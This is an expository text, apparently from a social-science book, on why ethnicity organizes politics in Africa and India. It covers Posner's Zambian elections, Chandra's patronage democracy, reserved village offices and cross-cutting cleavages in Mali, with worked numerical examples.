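In *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa*, Posner (2005) gives a general model of how people choose among their identities. He assumes that people value all their identities equally and use whichever one brings them the most public resources. In the model, the candidate with the most votes wins and shares the resources equally among members of his own group only. Voters therefore want to be in a minimum winning coalition, the smallest one that can take power, because its members share the gains with the fewest others.

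Suppose that 60 of a country's 100 people speak the majority language and 52 belong to the majority religion.

| | Majority religion | Minority religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Minority language | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The 32 people who belong to both majorities decide the outcome, because neither majority can win without them. If the government has $780 to hand out, they get $13 each in a coalition based on language and $15 each in one based on religion, so they choose religion. Religion then becomes the main political division, even though nobody in the country cares more about religion than about language.

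The others can only try to draw attention to a different division. The 28 who share only the majority language will insist that language matters most. The 20 who belong to neither majority lose under both divisions, so their best hope is to interest people in a third, such as region.

A switch from religion to language would cost the 32 only $2 each, but the 20 who share only the majority religion would lose everything. Those 20 therefore have as much to fear from the switch as from a ruler of the other religion.

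Posner's assumption that losers get nothing is too strong. In Francois and colleagues' data on African cabinets, described above, most people belonged to a group with at least one minister. But Posner points out that his argument only requires voters to expect more from a leader of their own group than from an outsider. The extra cabinet posts that rulers' groups received give voters some reason to expect this.

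### One-party and multiparty elections in Zambia

Zambia offers a better test than the border study because its election rules changed while its ethnic groups stayed the same. Zambians identify themselves by both tribe and language group. The country has about 70 tribes and four main language groups. Each tribe belongs to a single language group, but a name such as "Bemba" can refer to either the tribe or the language group.

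MIT News reports that when Posner began his research in 1993, many people told him that Bemba speakers were running the government for their own benefit. But the officials they complained about described themselves by tribe, as Bisa, Lunda or Mambwe. Both descriptions were accurate. Bemba speakers held an average of 55 percent of the six most senior government posts between 1965 and 1999, but many of these officials were not Bemba by tribe.

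In the model, the best identity depends on where the contest takes place. In a national contest, members of the Bemba tribe would prefer to share power only with one another. But the speakers of each of the other three main languages outnumber the tribe, so its members have to join with other Bemba speakers to win. In most rural constituencies, nearly everyone speaks the same language, so language can't separate winners from losers and voters divide by tribe instead.

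Zambia held multiparty elections until 1973, when it became a one-party state, and again from 1991. Under one-party rule, the presidency was never seriously contested and all candidates for parliament belonged to the same party, so the only real contests were local. In multiparty elections, each candidate's party tied him to a national coalition. Posner therefore expected rural voters to divide by tribe in one-party elections and by language in multiparty ones.

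Campaigns changed between multiparty and one-party rule. In the multiparty election of 1968, the main opposition party in the south told Tonga speakers that the Bemba would steal their cattle. All the Tonga-speaking tribes keep cattle, so the threat united them. Five years later, under one-party rule, candidates in the Zambezi district set two local tribes, the Lunda and the Luvale, against each other. In the southern constituency of Sinazongwe, where three candidates shared a tribe and language, voters divided by which chief's area each candidate came from.

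Ethnic campaigning usually happens out of public view, so examples like these can't settle the matter. Posner also compared where candidates ran and how people voted in rural constituencies.

| | One-party elections | Multiparty elections |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who belonged to the largest tribe in their constituency | 86% | 64% |
| Voters from the largest tribe who chose a candidate from that tribe | 72% | 68% |
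| Other voters who chose a candidate from the largest tribe | 38% | 52% |

The figures on candidates cover only two-candidate races, because someone from a smaller tribe may have a chance of winning a crowded race. Posner estimated the other figures from constituency totals.

The results support the model, though less strongly than its logic suggests. Voters from the largest tribe were almost as loyal to their tribe's candidates in multiparty elections as in one-party ones. Most of the change came from other voters, who crossed tribal lines more often when parties competed. When Posner looked only at constituencies where at least 85 percent of voters had a candidate from their own tribe, the increase in cross-tribal voting fell from 14 percentage points to 9, with wide margins of error.

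People from many language groups live in Zambia's towns, so the model predicts little tribal voting there under either system. Urban voters from the largest tribe in their constituency chose candidates from that tribe 34 percent of the time in one-party elections and 38 percent in multiparty ones, about as often as their neighbors from other tribes did. If one-party rule had simply made Zambians more tribal, tribal voting should have risen in the towns too.

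Posner later found a similar shift from local to broader identities when Kenya returned to multiparty elections in 1992. Moving a border can also change which division matters in politics. When Telugu and Tamil speakers shared the Indian state of Madras, language was the main division. After Telugu speakers got their own state in 1953, they divided by caste and region.

Politicians who would lose if people voted along the main social division often try to stir up fear along another. In the 1990s, the new National Party had strong support among Lozi speakers in western Zambia. According to a local politician interviewed by Posner, the governing party told Luvale voters there that they would be deported to Angola if the National Party won. The governing party needed to split the Lozi speakers, and because everyone in the province shared a language, tribe was the only ethnic division it could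 use.

### Keeping latecomers out

*Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together* (Fearon 1999) explains why a minimum winning coalition so often consists of people with the same ancestry, when it could in principle consist of party members or people with the same opinions. Everyone wants pork (American slang for much the same thing as patronage), and each additional winner leaves less for the rest. If people can become winners by joining a party, outsiders will join until membership is hardly worth having.

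Fearon expresses this with a simple condition. Let the total gains equal 1 and let c be the cost of joining the winners, as a fraction of that total. Outsiders join until the group has m′ members, where

c = 1/m′

Suppose a city of 100,000 people has $10 million to distribute, and a winning group of 52,000 gets $192 each. If outsiders can join for $125, they keep joining until the group reaches 80,000 and each member's share falls to $125. If joining costs $200, nobody joins, because that is more than the $192 share. Descent is a good way to exclude outsiders because people can't change who their parents were.

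Descent also gives politicians a simple rule for deciding who benefits. Legislators can make deals with each other individually, but a candidate who needs tens of thousands of votes has to promise benefits to a category of people.

Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the theory of ethnic conflict*, apply similar reasoning to groups that fight over resources. Members of the losing group may try to pass as winners, and ethnic markers make this harder. Let φ be the fraction of his own income y that a person gives up by passing. The groups are fighting over resources worth z per inhabitant. The winners take a share α and make up a fraction n of the population. Adapting the condition for open conflict in *Unpublished Appendix for “On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict”* (2012) to the losing side, a loser stays in his own group if

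φy ≥ αz/n − (1 − α)z/(1 − n)

The left side of the condition is what a person gives up by passing into the winning group, and the right side is the gain, which is what each winner gets minus what each loser gets. Damage from the fighting drops out because it reduces what a person would have in either group by the same proportion.

Suppose income is 10, the resources are worth 5 per inhabitant, and a group with 52 percent of the population takes 80 percent of them. Each member of that group gets 7.7 worth of resources and everyone else gets 2.1, so an outsider would gain 5.6 by passing as a member.

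- If passing costs 60 percent of income, nobody does it.
- If it costs 30 percent, losers pass until the winning group makes up two-thirds of the population, and each winner's share falls to 6.
- If it costs nothing, the winning group grows to 80 percent of the population. Everyone then gets 5, which is what equal sharing would have given them without a fight.

A group that expects the last outcome has no reason to start a conflict. Caselli and Coleman also find that conflict is rare when the contested resources are a very small part of a country's wealth, because there is little to win. It is also rare when they are a very large part, because people then have little income of their own to lose by passing as members of the winning group, so the winners can't keep the losers out.

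Fearon takes an example from Horowitz about seventeenth-century North America. English colonists at first called themselves Christians and called enslaved Africans heathens. Some of the enslaved then became Christians, and baptism could have become a way out of slavery. After about 1680 the colonists increasingly used "white" and "black" instead. Slaveholders needed a distinction that the people they enslaved could not escape by converting.

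Posner's view that people choose their identities and Fearon's view that they are stuck with them can both be right. A Bemba-speaking member of the Bisa tribe can present himself as a Bemba speaker or as a Bisa, depending on which is more useful, but he would find it much harder to become a Lozi. Politics can therefore change which division matters without letting people leave the losing side of it.

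The size of a coalition may also help explain why poor voters often don't unite against the rich. *Ethnicity or class?* (Huber 2014) attributes this to the large number of poor voters. If 80 percent of voters are poor, a coalition of all the poor has to spread its gains thinly. Poor voters whose ethnic group makes up 55 percent of the population may do better by supporting an ethnic party, even if some of its members are rich. The explanation applies only where the population is diverse enough to produce ethnic coalitions smaller than the coalition of the poor.

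### How quickly identities gain and lose importance

If people emphasize an identity because it helps them compete for power, that identity should matter more to them when power is at stake. Eifert, Miguel and Posner (2010), in *Political Competition and Ethnic Identification in Africa*, tested this with 22 opinion surveys of more than 35,000 people in ten African countries. Respondents were 1.8 percentage points more likely to identify primarily in ethnic terms for every month closer their survey was to a competitive presidential election. They were correspondingly less likely to identify by occupation or class.

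An identity can also lose importance within days. In *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2020) studied more than 70 official matches of African national football teams between 2000 and 2015. People interviewed just after their team won were less likely to report a strong ethnic identity, and more likely to trust people from other ethnic groups, than those interviewed just before the match. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations also had less violent conflict over the next six months than countries that narrowly missed out.

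The election result fits Posner's model well, but the football result doesn't, because a victory doesn't change the size of any group or what its members would gain from holding power. The football result suggests that shared emotion also affects which identity people emphasize, at least briefly.

Some people go further and change the ethnic group they say they belong to. Green (2021) found in *The Politics of Ethnic Identity in Sub-Saharan Africa* that when the presidency passed to a different ethnic group, more people identified with that group, especially in highly autocratic countries. This challenges Padró i Miquel's model, in which supporters fear the succession partly because they can't change groups. But telling an interviewer that one belongs to the ruling group is much easier than persuading an official who is handing out jobs.

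### Whether history and prejudice decide the matter

One objection is that people don't choose their political identities based on group size. Only some divisions have centuries of grievance behind them. Many scholars have argued that people mobilize around the identity they feel most deeply, whether that feeling comes from the nature of the identity, its history or the work of politicians.

History limits which social divisions can become political. In *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Cleavages*, Posner (2003) traces Zambia's language divisions to the colonial period. The colonial government and the mining companies made access to their resources depend on a person's tribe or language, so people learned to compete as members of tribes and language groups. After independence, provinces became a third basis for competition because the government began to distribute development money through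 them. Group size can explain which of these divisions mattered in a given election, but not why they were available.

A division can also persist because of its history, even when it no longer serves the people who keep it going. Fearon compares choosing a political identity to meeting someone in a city without having agreed on a place. Each person tries to go where others will go, and past practice is often the best guide.

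Suppose politics in the earlier example is already organized by language. The 32 people in both majorities would each gain $2 if they all switched to religion, but anyone who switches alone changes nothing. Language can therefore remain the main division for a long time unless a politician persuades enough people to switch together.

Prejudice has a similar effect. If the 32 dislike speakers of the minority language so much that sharing power with them feels like a loss of more than $2, they will keep language as the dividing line even if switching is easy. Politicians can increase that dislike deliberately, as Glaeser argues they did in the American South.

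Posner's evidence shows that old attachments do not always prevail, since the same Zambians responded to different appeals when the election rules changed. But tribe and language were already familiar divisions there, and switching between them did not require anyone to make peace with a hated enemy. A much harder test would be whether Hutu and Tutsi voters in Rwanda would unite by region or class if group sizes made that advantageous.

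## Ethnic voting as a guess about who will receive patronage

Even when everyone knows which groups are rivals, voters have to work out which candidate will look after them. In *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed*, Chandra (2003) argues that voters in many democracies judge this by ethnicity because they have little other information about who gets favors from whom.

Chandra's account applies to what she calls patronage democracies, where voters choose leaders in competitive elections, the state controls most jobs and services, and elected officials can decide which individuals get them. She shows that India fits this description and suggests that Nigeria, Zambia, Senegal and some American cities have fit it at times.

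### How favors come to follow ethnicity

The argument runs as follows:

1. Politicians trade favors for votes. An official who decides who gets a government job or a bed in a public hospital can give it to someone who will support him.
2. One vote buys very little, so voters band together. Most members of a group that backs the winner will get nothing this year, but their chances are better than an outsider's. Chandra compares joining a group to buying a lottery ticket.
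3. Politicians can't openly promise to bend the rules, so voters judge them by who benefited in the past.
4. Voters rarely know the beneficiaries personally. They read names in a newspaper or see faces in a government office, and these reveal ethnicity better than anything else.
5. Voters conclude that favors follow ethnicity, even if the real reason was that the official and the new clerk went to the same school.
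6. Politicians who want credit for their favors therefore have to hand them out along ethnic lines, which confirms what voters believed.

The fourth step depends on names being a poor guide to class or occupation. People could choose surnames based on their work, but their children would inherit the name without the job. Some Parsis in India took such surnames in the nineteenth century. Ardeshir Vakil, whose surname means "lawyer", is a writer, and Nari Contractor was a cricketer.

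A politician's reason for favoring his own group is less obvious when another group is larger. Chandra argues that if voters learned to trust outsiders, politicians of every background could compete for the largest group. A politician who mainly helps his own group teaches voters to discount outsiders' promises, so he has to compete only with coethnics. If his group is too small to win, he can do some favors for others or define his group more broadly. On this account, politicians from rival groups all benefit when voters distrust outsiders.

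Politicians have found ways to trade favors for votes despite the secret ballot, which lets a voter accept a favor and vote for someone else. In New Haven, Connecticut, a bell rang when someone pulled the lever for a straight party vote. In Senegal in 1993, officials posted results for polling stations of about 200 voters, so local patrons could tell roughly how each village had voted.

In Chandra's account, voters first compare how many of their coethnics hold important posts in each party, because those people will probably get the government posts if the party wins. They then estimate whether their group has enough voters to put the party they prefer in power, or at least to decide who governs. If it doesn't, they vote for another party.

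### The Bahujan Samaj Party in three Indian states

Chandra developed the argument by studying the Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP) between 1984 and 1998. The party appealed mainly to the Scheduled Castes, more than 400 castes that Hindu society historically treated as "untouchable". They make up about 16.5 percent of India's population. Chandra carried out more than 200 interviews with party leaders and workers, followed campaigns in 20 constituencies and analyzed election surveys.

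The BSP made the same appeal under the same voting system in every state, but its results varied widely. In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, it won an average of 59 percent of the Scheduled Caste vote over five parliamentary elections. In a second group of states, its share ranged from 18 to 47 percent, and in most states it won almost nothing.

Chandra explains the difference by comparing three states. In Uttar Pradesh, the BSP gave more posts to politicians from the Chamar caste than its competitors did, and Chamars are a majority of the Scheduled Castes there. Alliances with other parties also gave it a real chance of governing. In Punjab, the party again favored Chamars, but they are a minority of that state's Scheduled Castes, and the BSP did not form the alliances it needed to win. In Karnataka, other parties already gave Scheduled Caste politicians many posts, so voters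 had little reason to switch to the BSP.

The explanation fits these states well, but that is weaker evidence for it because Chandra developed it from them. She also applied it to three other Indian parties, including the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which won only about a quarter of the Hindu vote in 1991.

People attached to a group don't automatically vote for its party. In the British elections of 1992 and 1997, the Scottish National Party won about 20 percent of the vote in Scotland, although over 60 percent of Scots said they felt more Scottish than British, or Scottish and not British.

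The comparison of the three states supports the idea of head counting, but it does not show whether the BSP's supporters wanted favors or respect. A Chamar voter who wanted either one would prefer the party with the most Chamar leaders and want it to win. Chandra allows for both motives, since voters may take pride in seeing one of their own in office. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Politics of Dignity*, puts respect first, arguing that low-status groups in India seek representation to reduce social hierarchy.

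### A corrupt coethnic or an honest rival

If politicians favor their own ethnic group, a voter can have good reason to choose a corrupt candidate from his group over an honest one from a rival group. Suppose the honest candidate would provide public services worth 50 to each household, while the corrupt coethnic would steal some of the money and provide services worth only 35. Either winner will also hand out jobs worth 100 each. The voter thinks he has a 30 percent chance of getting a job from the coethnic and a 5 percent chance of getting one from the rival.

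The voter expects 65 from the corrupt coethnic (35 + 30) and 55 from the honest rival (50 + 5), so he votes for the coethnic. If he thought the rival would give him a 20 percent chance of a job, he would expect 70 and vote for the rival. The coethnic can steal and still win his vote because he doesn't expect the rival to give him a job.

This does not explain why voters can't elect an honest coethnic instead. Splitting the group's vote could let the rival group take power, which is also the danger of removing a ruler in Padró i Miquel's model. Suppose the voter's group makes up 55 percent of the electorate and the rival group 45 percent. If an honest challenger from the larger group takes 11 percentage points of the vote from the corrupt candidate, the corrupt candidate is left with 44 and the rival wins. Each voter in the larger group might prefer the honest challenger but be afraid to support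 him unless almost everyone else in the group does too.

Banerjee and Pande (2007), in *Parochial Politics*, studied how ethnic loyalties affect the honesty of winning politicians. In their model, two parties each field a candidate of random quality, and voters care about both the candidate's quality and which group the party represents. If one group is larger, the typical voter belongs to it, and the smaller group's party can win only if its candidate is better by some margin.

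If quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 and a minority candidate needs a margin of 4 to win, a majority candidate who scores 3 beats a minority candidate who scores 6. Winners from the majority party average 5.7, while those from the minority party average 8. The worse candidate wins about a third of the time. If the groups are the same size, no margin is needed, the better candidate always wins, and winners from both parties average 6.7. Stronger ethnic loyalty should therefore do the most damage where one group clearly outnumbers the other, and none where the groups are equal in size.

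Banerjee and Pande tested this in 102 randomly chosen constituencies in Uttar Pradesh. They compared the elections of 1980 and 1996 because parties representing lower castes, including the BSP, had grown rapidly in between. By 1996, more than 70 percent of voters said they supported a party that represented their caste group. In 2003, the researchers asked journalists and politicians from each period to rate winners and runners-up for corruption. Respondents also rated three imaginary politicians, so the researchers could correct for differences in how harshly people judged.

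Where lower castes made up between 20 and 60 percent of the population, corruption changed by about the same amount among winners from all parties. Where they made up only 10 percent, corruption rose 2 points more, on a seven-point scale, among winners from the two main parties associated with upper castes than among winners from lower-caste parties. Where they made up 70 percent, it rose about 2 points more among the lower-caste parties' winners. The average increase over the period was only 0.2 points.

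These effects are large, and the reversal makes it hard to attribute them to one party or a general decline in standards. However, they come from the most lopsided constituencies, where the estimates depend heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to the data. Some respondents were also recalling an election from 23 years earlier. Banerjee and Pande checked reports about 75 politicians against police records. The reports matched the records in 84 percent of cases where all the respondents agreed, and in 75 percent of the others.

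Voters don't seem to have gained better services in return for tolerating corruption. Banerjee and Pande found no evidence that winners who were more corrupt built more roads or schools, or brought electricity to more villages. These winners may or may not have given jobs to their supporters. Banerjee and Pande add that their results don't depend on why people vote for their own group. Voters may expect favors, feel an attachment, or want protection from a rival party that would rob them, as in Padró i Miquel's model.

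### What happens when voters know more

If ethnicity is only a shortcut, voters should rely on it less when they have better information. Munshi and Rosenzweig, two economists who study caste politics, describe how citizens who know little about the candidates vote mechanically along ethnic lines and so elect incompetent or corrupt leaders.

Some evidence supports this view. Conroy-Krutz (2013), in *Information and Ethnic Politics in Africa*, found in an experiment in Uganda that people relied less on ethnicity when they learned more about the candidates. Casey (2015), in *Crossing Party Lines*, compared local and national elections in Sierra Leone. In the local elections, voters knew more about the candidates and were more willing to vote against the party traditionally linked to their ethnic group.

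But voters' response to information about a politician's record can depend on whether the politician is a coethnic. In *Ethnic Voting and Accountability in Africa*, Carlson (2015) asked Ugandans to choose between imaginary candidates and found that a good record helped mainly coethnics of the voter. Adida and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing or Reinforcing In-Group Preferences?*, gave voters in Benin information about their legislators' performance. Voters rewarded good performance only if the legislator was a coethnic and punished bad performance only if the legislator was not. The Benin study was part of Metaketa, a coordinated set of trials in several countries. On average across those trials, information about politicians' performance had no detectable effect on how people voted.

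The Ugandan result makes sense if voters expect a capable politician from another ethnic group to use his abilities for someone else's benefit. The Benin result looks more like ethnic attachment, because a voter who wanted only patronage should still mind if a coethnic legislator does his job badly.

The null results don't show that voters are blindly loyal, because information about performance may not change which candidate a voter expects to gain more from. In the earlier example, suppose the voter learns that his coethnic steals even more than he thought, leaving services worth 30 instead of 35. He still expects more from the coethnic (60) than from the rival (55), so his vote doesn't change. If he learned instead that the coethnic gives nearly all the jobs to his own relatives, leaving the voter only a 10 percent chance of getting one, he would expect 45 from the coethnic and switch.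 Evidence about who actually receives patronage may therefore change votes even when exposing theft does not.

### Voters who live among another group

Where a person lives can also change what he expects from a politician. Unlike a job, which goes to one person, a rural clinic serves everyone nearby. If politicians build clinics where their coethnics live, a voter surrounded by another group may do best when that group's politician wins.

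Ichino and Nathan (2013), in *Crossing the Line*, tested this in Ghana by combining survey data with election results from individual polling stations, whose locations they mapped. They compared similar voters in places with different ethnic populations. Where another group was locally dominant, voters were less likely to support their own group's party and more likely to support the dominant group's. Brown and Ichino explain that it makes sense for people who live mostly among their coethnics to support their own group's party.

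Expected benefits can explain this more easily than simple attachment to one's group can, because moving to another village doesn't change a person's ancestry. Another possible explanation is that people in the local minority fear intimidation if they support the wrong party. The expected-benefits explanation applies less well to jobs, which a politician can give to coethnics wherever they live.

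Cities show a similar contrast. According to *Local Ethnic Geography, Expectations of Favoritism, and Voting in Urban Ghana*, ethnic voting is as common in some urban neighborhoods as in the countryside but almost absent in others in the same city. This variation depends on the neighborhood's diversity and wealth, not on how strongly residents identify with their ethnic group.

Ethnic attachment may still have some effect on voting, and politics can strengthen it. *Political competition and ethnic identification in Africa* found that people identified more strongly with their ethnic group as a competitive election approached. A voter might start by supporting a coethnic candidate for practical reasons and come to feel loyal to him during the campaign.

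### Reserved village offices as a test of fear

None of this evidence isolates the fear of losing power to another group. The evidence from the village offices that Maharashtra reserves by lottery, described above, comes closest. Each reservation covers a whole category of disadvantaged castes, so it protects a sub-caste from its rivals only if no other large sub-caste in the village belongs to the same category. Nearly all the villages studied met this condition.

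An example with invented numbers shows why group size matters. Suppose a village head brings each household in his own sub-caste special projects worth 10 and also provides general services, such as anti-poverty programs. A challenger from the same sub-caste offers general services worth 8. A head from another group would provide general services worth 4 and no special projects. The table shows the least that the group's usual leader must offer to keep its support, counting only the next term.

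| Size of the group | Chance of winning with the usual leader | Chance of winning with the challenger | Services he must offer in an open election | Services he must offer if the office is reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 2% | 2% | 8 | 8 |
| Middle-sized | 60% | 40% | 3.3 | 8 |
| Very large | 95% | 93% | 7.7 | 8 |

The leader of the middle-sized group can offer less than half of what the challenger offers because his supporters are afraid to replace him. Reserving the office removes that fear, so he has to match the challenger. The other two leaders have little or no such advantage to lose.

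This matches Anderson and Francois's finding that only middle-sized groups gained from reservations. Villages had plenty of room for improvement, since the average one offered about 5 of the 15 main government programs in the study, and only a fifth had activated a scheme that guaranteed paid work to rural households. The gains remained when Anderson and Francois lowered the minimum size of a middle-sized group from 25 to 20 percent of the village, or raised the maximum from 50 to 60 percent.

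Two further results support the fear explanation. First, the gains were larger where the head's sub-caste lived close together. A head can more easily direct a road or a well to his own people if they share a neighborhood, so they have more to lose when another group takes over. Second, reserving the office for women did not improve village government. This also keeps many sitting heads from running again, but it doesn't protect a sub-caste from its rivals, since villagers organize politically by caste, not gender.

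Better candidates don't seem to explain the gains. Earlier research summarized by Ideas for India, an economics website, found that reservations tended to bring in leaders with less wealth, education and experience. Anderson and Francois found no sign that reservations improved the education, occupation or landholdings of heads in the middle-sized groups specifically, but they could not measure honesty.

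The pattern also fits poorly with the main alternatives. In Banerjee and Pande's model, a small group can win an open election only with an excellent candidate, so reserving the office should lower the quality of small groups' leaders most. Munshi and Rosenzweig argue that a caste can use its social ties to make a leader serve it. If so, larger groups should get better leaders whether or not the office is reserved. But their argument concerns unpaid village council members, and may be right about them even if it doesn't apply to the paid and much more powerful head.

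The test's one important weakness is that the lottery determines which offices are reserved, but not the size of the sub-caste that ends up in charge. Reservations change who wins, so villages led by a middle-sized group with a reservation may differ from villages led by one without. Anderson and Francois reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by showing that the results hold when they control for caste composition, geography and other differences, and when they leave out villages led by Marathas, the dominant upper caste.

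These villages are also a problem for Chandra's account. She expects ethnic favoritism to weaken when local officials control patronage, because neighbors know one another and don't have to guess from names. The villages had only 1,500 to 2,500 people, yet caste still organized their politics. Ethnic voting can evidently survive even when voters have enough information, although a lack of information may have started it.

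A reservation guarantees that the office will stay within a certain category of castes, without making villagers less attached to their caste or giving them more information about the candidates. If that guarantee improved village government, members of the middle-sized groups had tolerated bad leaders at least partly out of fear that a rival group would take office. In the smallest and largest groups, where reservations changed little, people may feel just as loyal to their caste, but their leaders can't use the threat of a rival to get away with doing less.

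## Overlapping identities as a limit on fear

Even without reserved offices, a group may be less afraid of losing power if some of its members have another tie to the rival leader, because losing power would then do less harm. They might, for example, share his religion but speak a different language.

Social scientists have long written about overlapping identities. The German sociologist Georg Simmel described modern people as members of many groups at once. In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientists Robert Dahl, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan considered what such ties meant for democracy. Cross-cutting cleavages are divisions that do not coincide, so opponents on one are often allies on another. The usual claim is that this makes people harder to set against each other.

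Selway (2011) reports in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* that interest in the idea faded in the 1970s. Scholars had no data to compare countries, and Arend Lijphart had argued that democracy could work regardless of a society's divisions.

### Measuring the overlap

Selway measures how well one identity predicts another. If a person's ethnic group reveals nothing about his religion, the two divisions cut across each other perfectly. The score is

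1 − √(χ² / nm)

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever division has fewer. To find χ², we work out how many people would be in each combination of ethnicity and religion if the two were unrelated. We subtract that expected number from the actual one, square the difference, divide by the expected number, and add up the results.

Three hypothetical populations each have 100 people, split evenly between Blue and Green and between the religions Alpha and Beta. The first and last are Selway's examples, scaled to 100 people.

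| | Blue Alpha | Blue Beta | Green Alpha | Green Beta | χ² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully overlapping | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Fully cross-cut | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

If ethnicity and religion were unrelated, each combination would have 25 people. In the first population, every combination differs from this by 25 and adds 25²/25, or 25, to χ². This makes χ² 100 and the score 1 − √(100/100), or zero.

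Switzerland scores 0.70 for language and religion. Its French and German speakers are each divided between Protestants and Catholics, but nearly all its Italian speakers are Catholic. Israel has the lowest score, 0.05, because its Arabic speakers are overwhelmingly Muslim and its Hebrew speakers are almost all Jewish.

A high score doesn't always mean that people have useful ties across ethnic lines. When everyone shares a religion, a leader can't use it to decide whom to favor, so sharing it with him doesn't protect anyone. Latin America scores highest of all regions because most people in every ethnic group are Catholic. Sub-Saharan Africa averages about 0.8 because either Christianity or Islam dominates in most of its countries, yet the region supplies most of the evidence for the fear-of-replacement models.

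### What a second tie does to extraction

We can add a second tie to Padró i Miquel's model with a simplified extension that leaves its tax rules unchanged. Suppose a rival ruler would treat a member of the present ruler's group as one of his own with probability s. In the symmetric worked example, life under a rival costs each member θ + R, or 2 a year. The expected loss is now only (1 − s) times as large, so the most the ruler can take becomes

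Φ = Ψ(1 − s)(θ + R)

If s is zero, he takes 2.57 from each supporter, as before. If s is one half, the loss his supporters fear is halved and he can take only 1.29. Each of them then keeps 8.71 instead of 7.43.

The fully cross-cut population fits this case if every ruler favors anyone who shares his ethnicity or religion, and nobody knows which religion the next Green leader will have. Each Blue then has an even chance of sharing that leader's religion. In the partly overlapping population, the average chance is only 32 percent, and the ruler can take 1.75.

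This halving is probably close to the best case. A rival ruler may be able to give patronage to people who share his religion but unable to spare them the higher tax on their crop. The feared loss then falls only from 2 to 1.5, and extraction falls only to 1.93.

Fear also depends on what people know about the successor. If they know the next Green leader would be an Alpha, Blue Alphas have nothing to fear from him, but Blue Betas have as much to fear as before. A ruler who can survive on the support of Blue Betas alone can still take 2.57 from each of them.

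Finally, the second identity has to matter in politics. If jobs and projects depend on ethnicity alone, s is zero even in a population that scores 1. In Africa, other identities seem to matter much less than ethnicity. In *Coethnics Covote in Africa*, Müller-Crepon and Bormann (2026) compared pairs of survey respondents in 28 countries. Two people with the same mother tongue were 17 percentage points more likely to intend to vote the same way, after adjusting for other things they had in common. Sharing a religion, an occupation or a level of education also made a difference, but ethnicity's effect was at least four times as large.

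### Joking cousins in Mali

Mali has long been an exception to this pattern. Its people belong to many ethnic groups, but its parties haven't formed along ethnic lines, and ethnicity is a poor predictor of how a person votes. One proposed explanation is *cousinage*, or joking kinship. Families with certain surnames formed alliances centuries ago, when much of the region belonged to the Mali Empire. Today a Keita who meets a Coulibaly for the first time may greet him with standard insults and jokes, which both understand as a sign of their bond. Many of these alliances cross ethnic lines, including this one between the Keita, who are Malinke, and the Coulibaly, who are Bambara.

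Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, tested whether these ties affect how voters see politicians. *Natural and Field Experiments* (Dunning 2008) describes the design. The researchers filmed two Malian actors giving the same campaign speech in Bambara, the common language of the capital, Bamako. In every neighborhood of the city, they approached people outside their homes or knocked on doors, and showed each volunteer a speech on a portable screen with headphones.

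The researchers varied only what the viewer learned about the politician's surname. A surname in Mali reveals both ethnicity and joking ties, so the researchers could vary the two separately. The table shows names that a viewer called Keita might hear.

| | Joking cousin | Not a joking cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Same ethnic group | Sissoko | Diané |
| Different ethnic group | Coulibaly | Diallo |

In a fifth condition the viewer heard no surname. In a sixth the politician had the viewer's own surname, which helped separate the effect of kinship or ethnicity from a simple liking for one's own name. The researchers assigned viewers to conditions at random. Afterward viewers rated the speech and the politician's competence, likeability and intelligence, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

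The researchers needed several attempts to get the names right. In early trials, viewers correctly named the politician's ethnic group 75 percent of the time but were worse at identifying which surnames were joking cousins of their own. Malians disagree about some of these alliances. The researchers therefore interviewed local informants and rebuilt their list of more than 200 surnames around the alliances that nearly everyone recognized.

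*Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* (Dunning and Harrison 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that viewers found the politician's promises more credible if he was their coethnic or their joking cousin. Neither tie became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate, because the two divided people along different lines.

In Padró i Miquel's model, a rival group's leader has no such credibility, but the experiment suggests that a joking cousin from another group can have some. In the extension above, the cousin's surname raises s.

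The experiment is weaker evidence about why ethnic voting is rare in Mali as a whole. Voters in a real election know much more about a candidate than his surname, and the volunteers included too few women to represent the city. Joking kinship is also common in Guinea, where recent presidential elections have divided many Malinke and Peulh voters. So the custom may help keep ethnicity out of elections, but it can't be enough by itself.

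Marriage can create a similar tie. Benin's president Thomas Boni Yayi married a woman from another ethnic group. Adida, Combes and colleagues (2016) found in *The Spousal Bump* that reminding members of her group of the marriage increased their support for him.

### Cross-cutting ties and civil war

If cross-cutting ties make people less afraid of each other, countries with such ties should have fewer civil wars. In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, Gubler and Selway (2012) used data from more than 100 countries and found that civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity.

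Their explanation is more about how hard it is to organize a rebellion than about the fear of a rival ruler. In a cross-cut society, fewer potential fighters identify with an ethnic cause. Rebel leaders also have less social control over members of their own ethnic group, and news travels less easily within it. A poor farmer whose neighbors come from several ethnic groups is harder to recruit and easier to report to the police.

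*Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (Selway 2010), an earlier study of ethnicity and religion alone, found that the effect of cross-cutting depended on how ethnically divided the country was. This makes sense, because a country with hardly any ethnic division has little for religion to cut across.

There are good reasons to doubt that cross-cutting ties cause all of this twelvefold difference. Pollsters rarely work in countries at war, and Selway's data set includes only 37 of the 61 countries where a civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008, and only 20 of 46 countries in West, Central, East and southern Africa. The comparison may understate the effect of cross-cutting ties if divisions in the missing countries tend to overlap, or overstate it if they tend to cut across each other.

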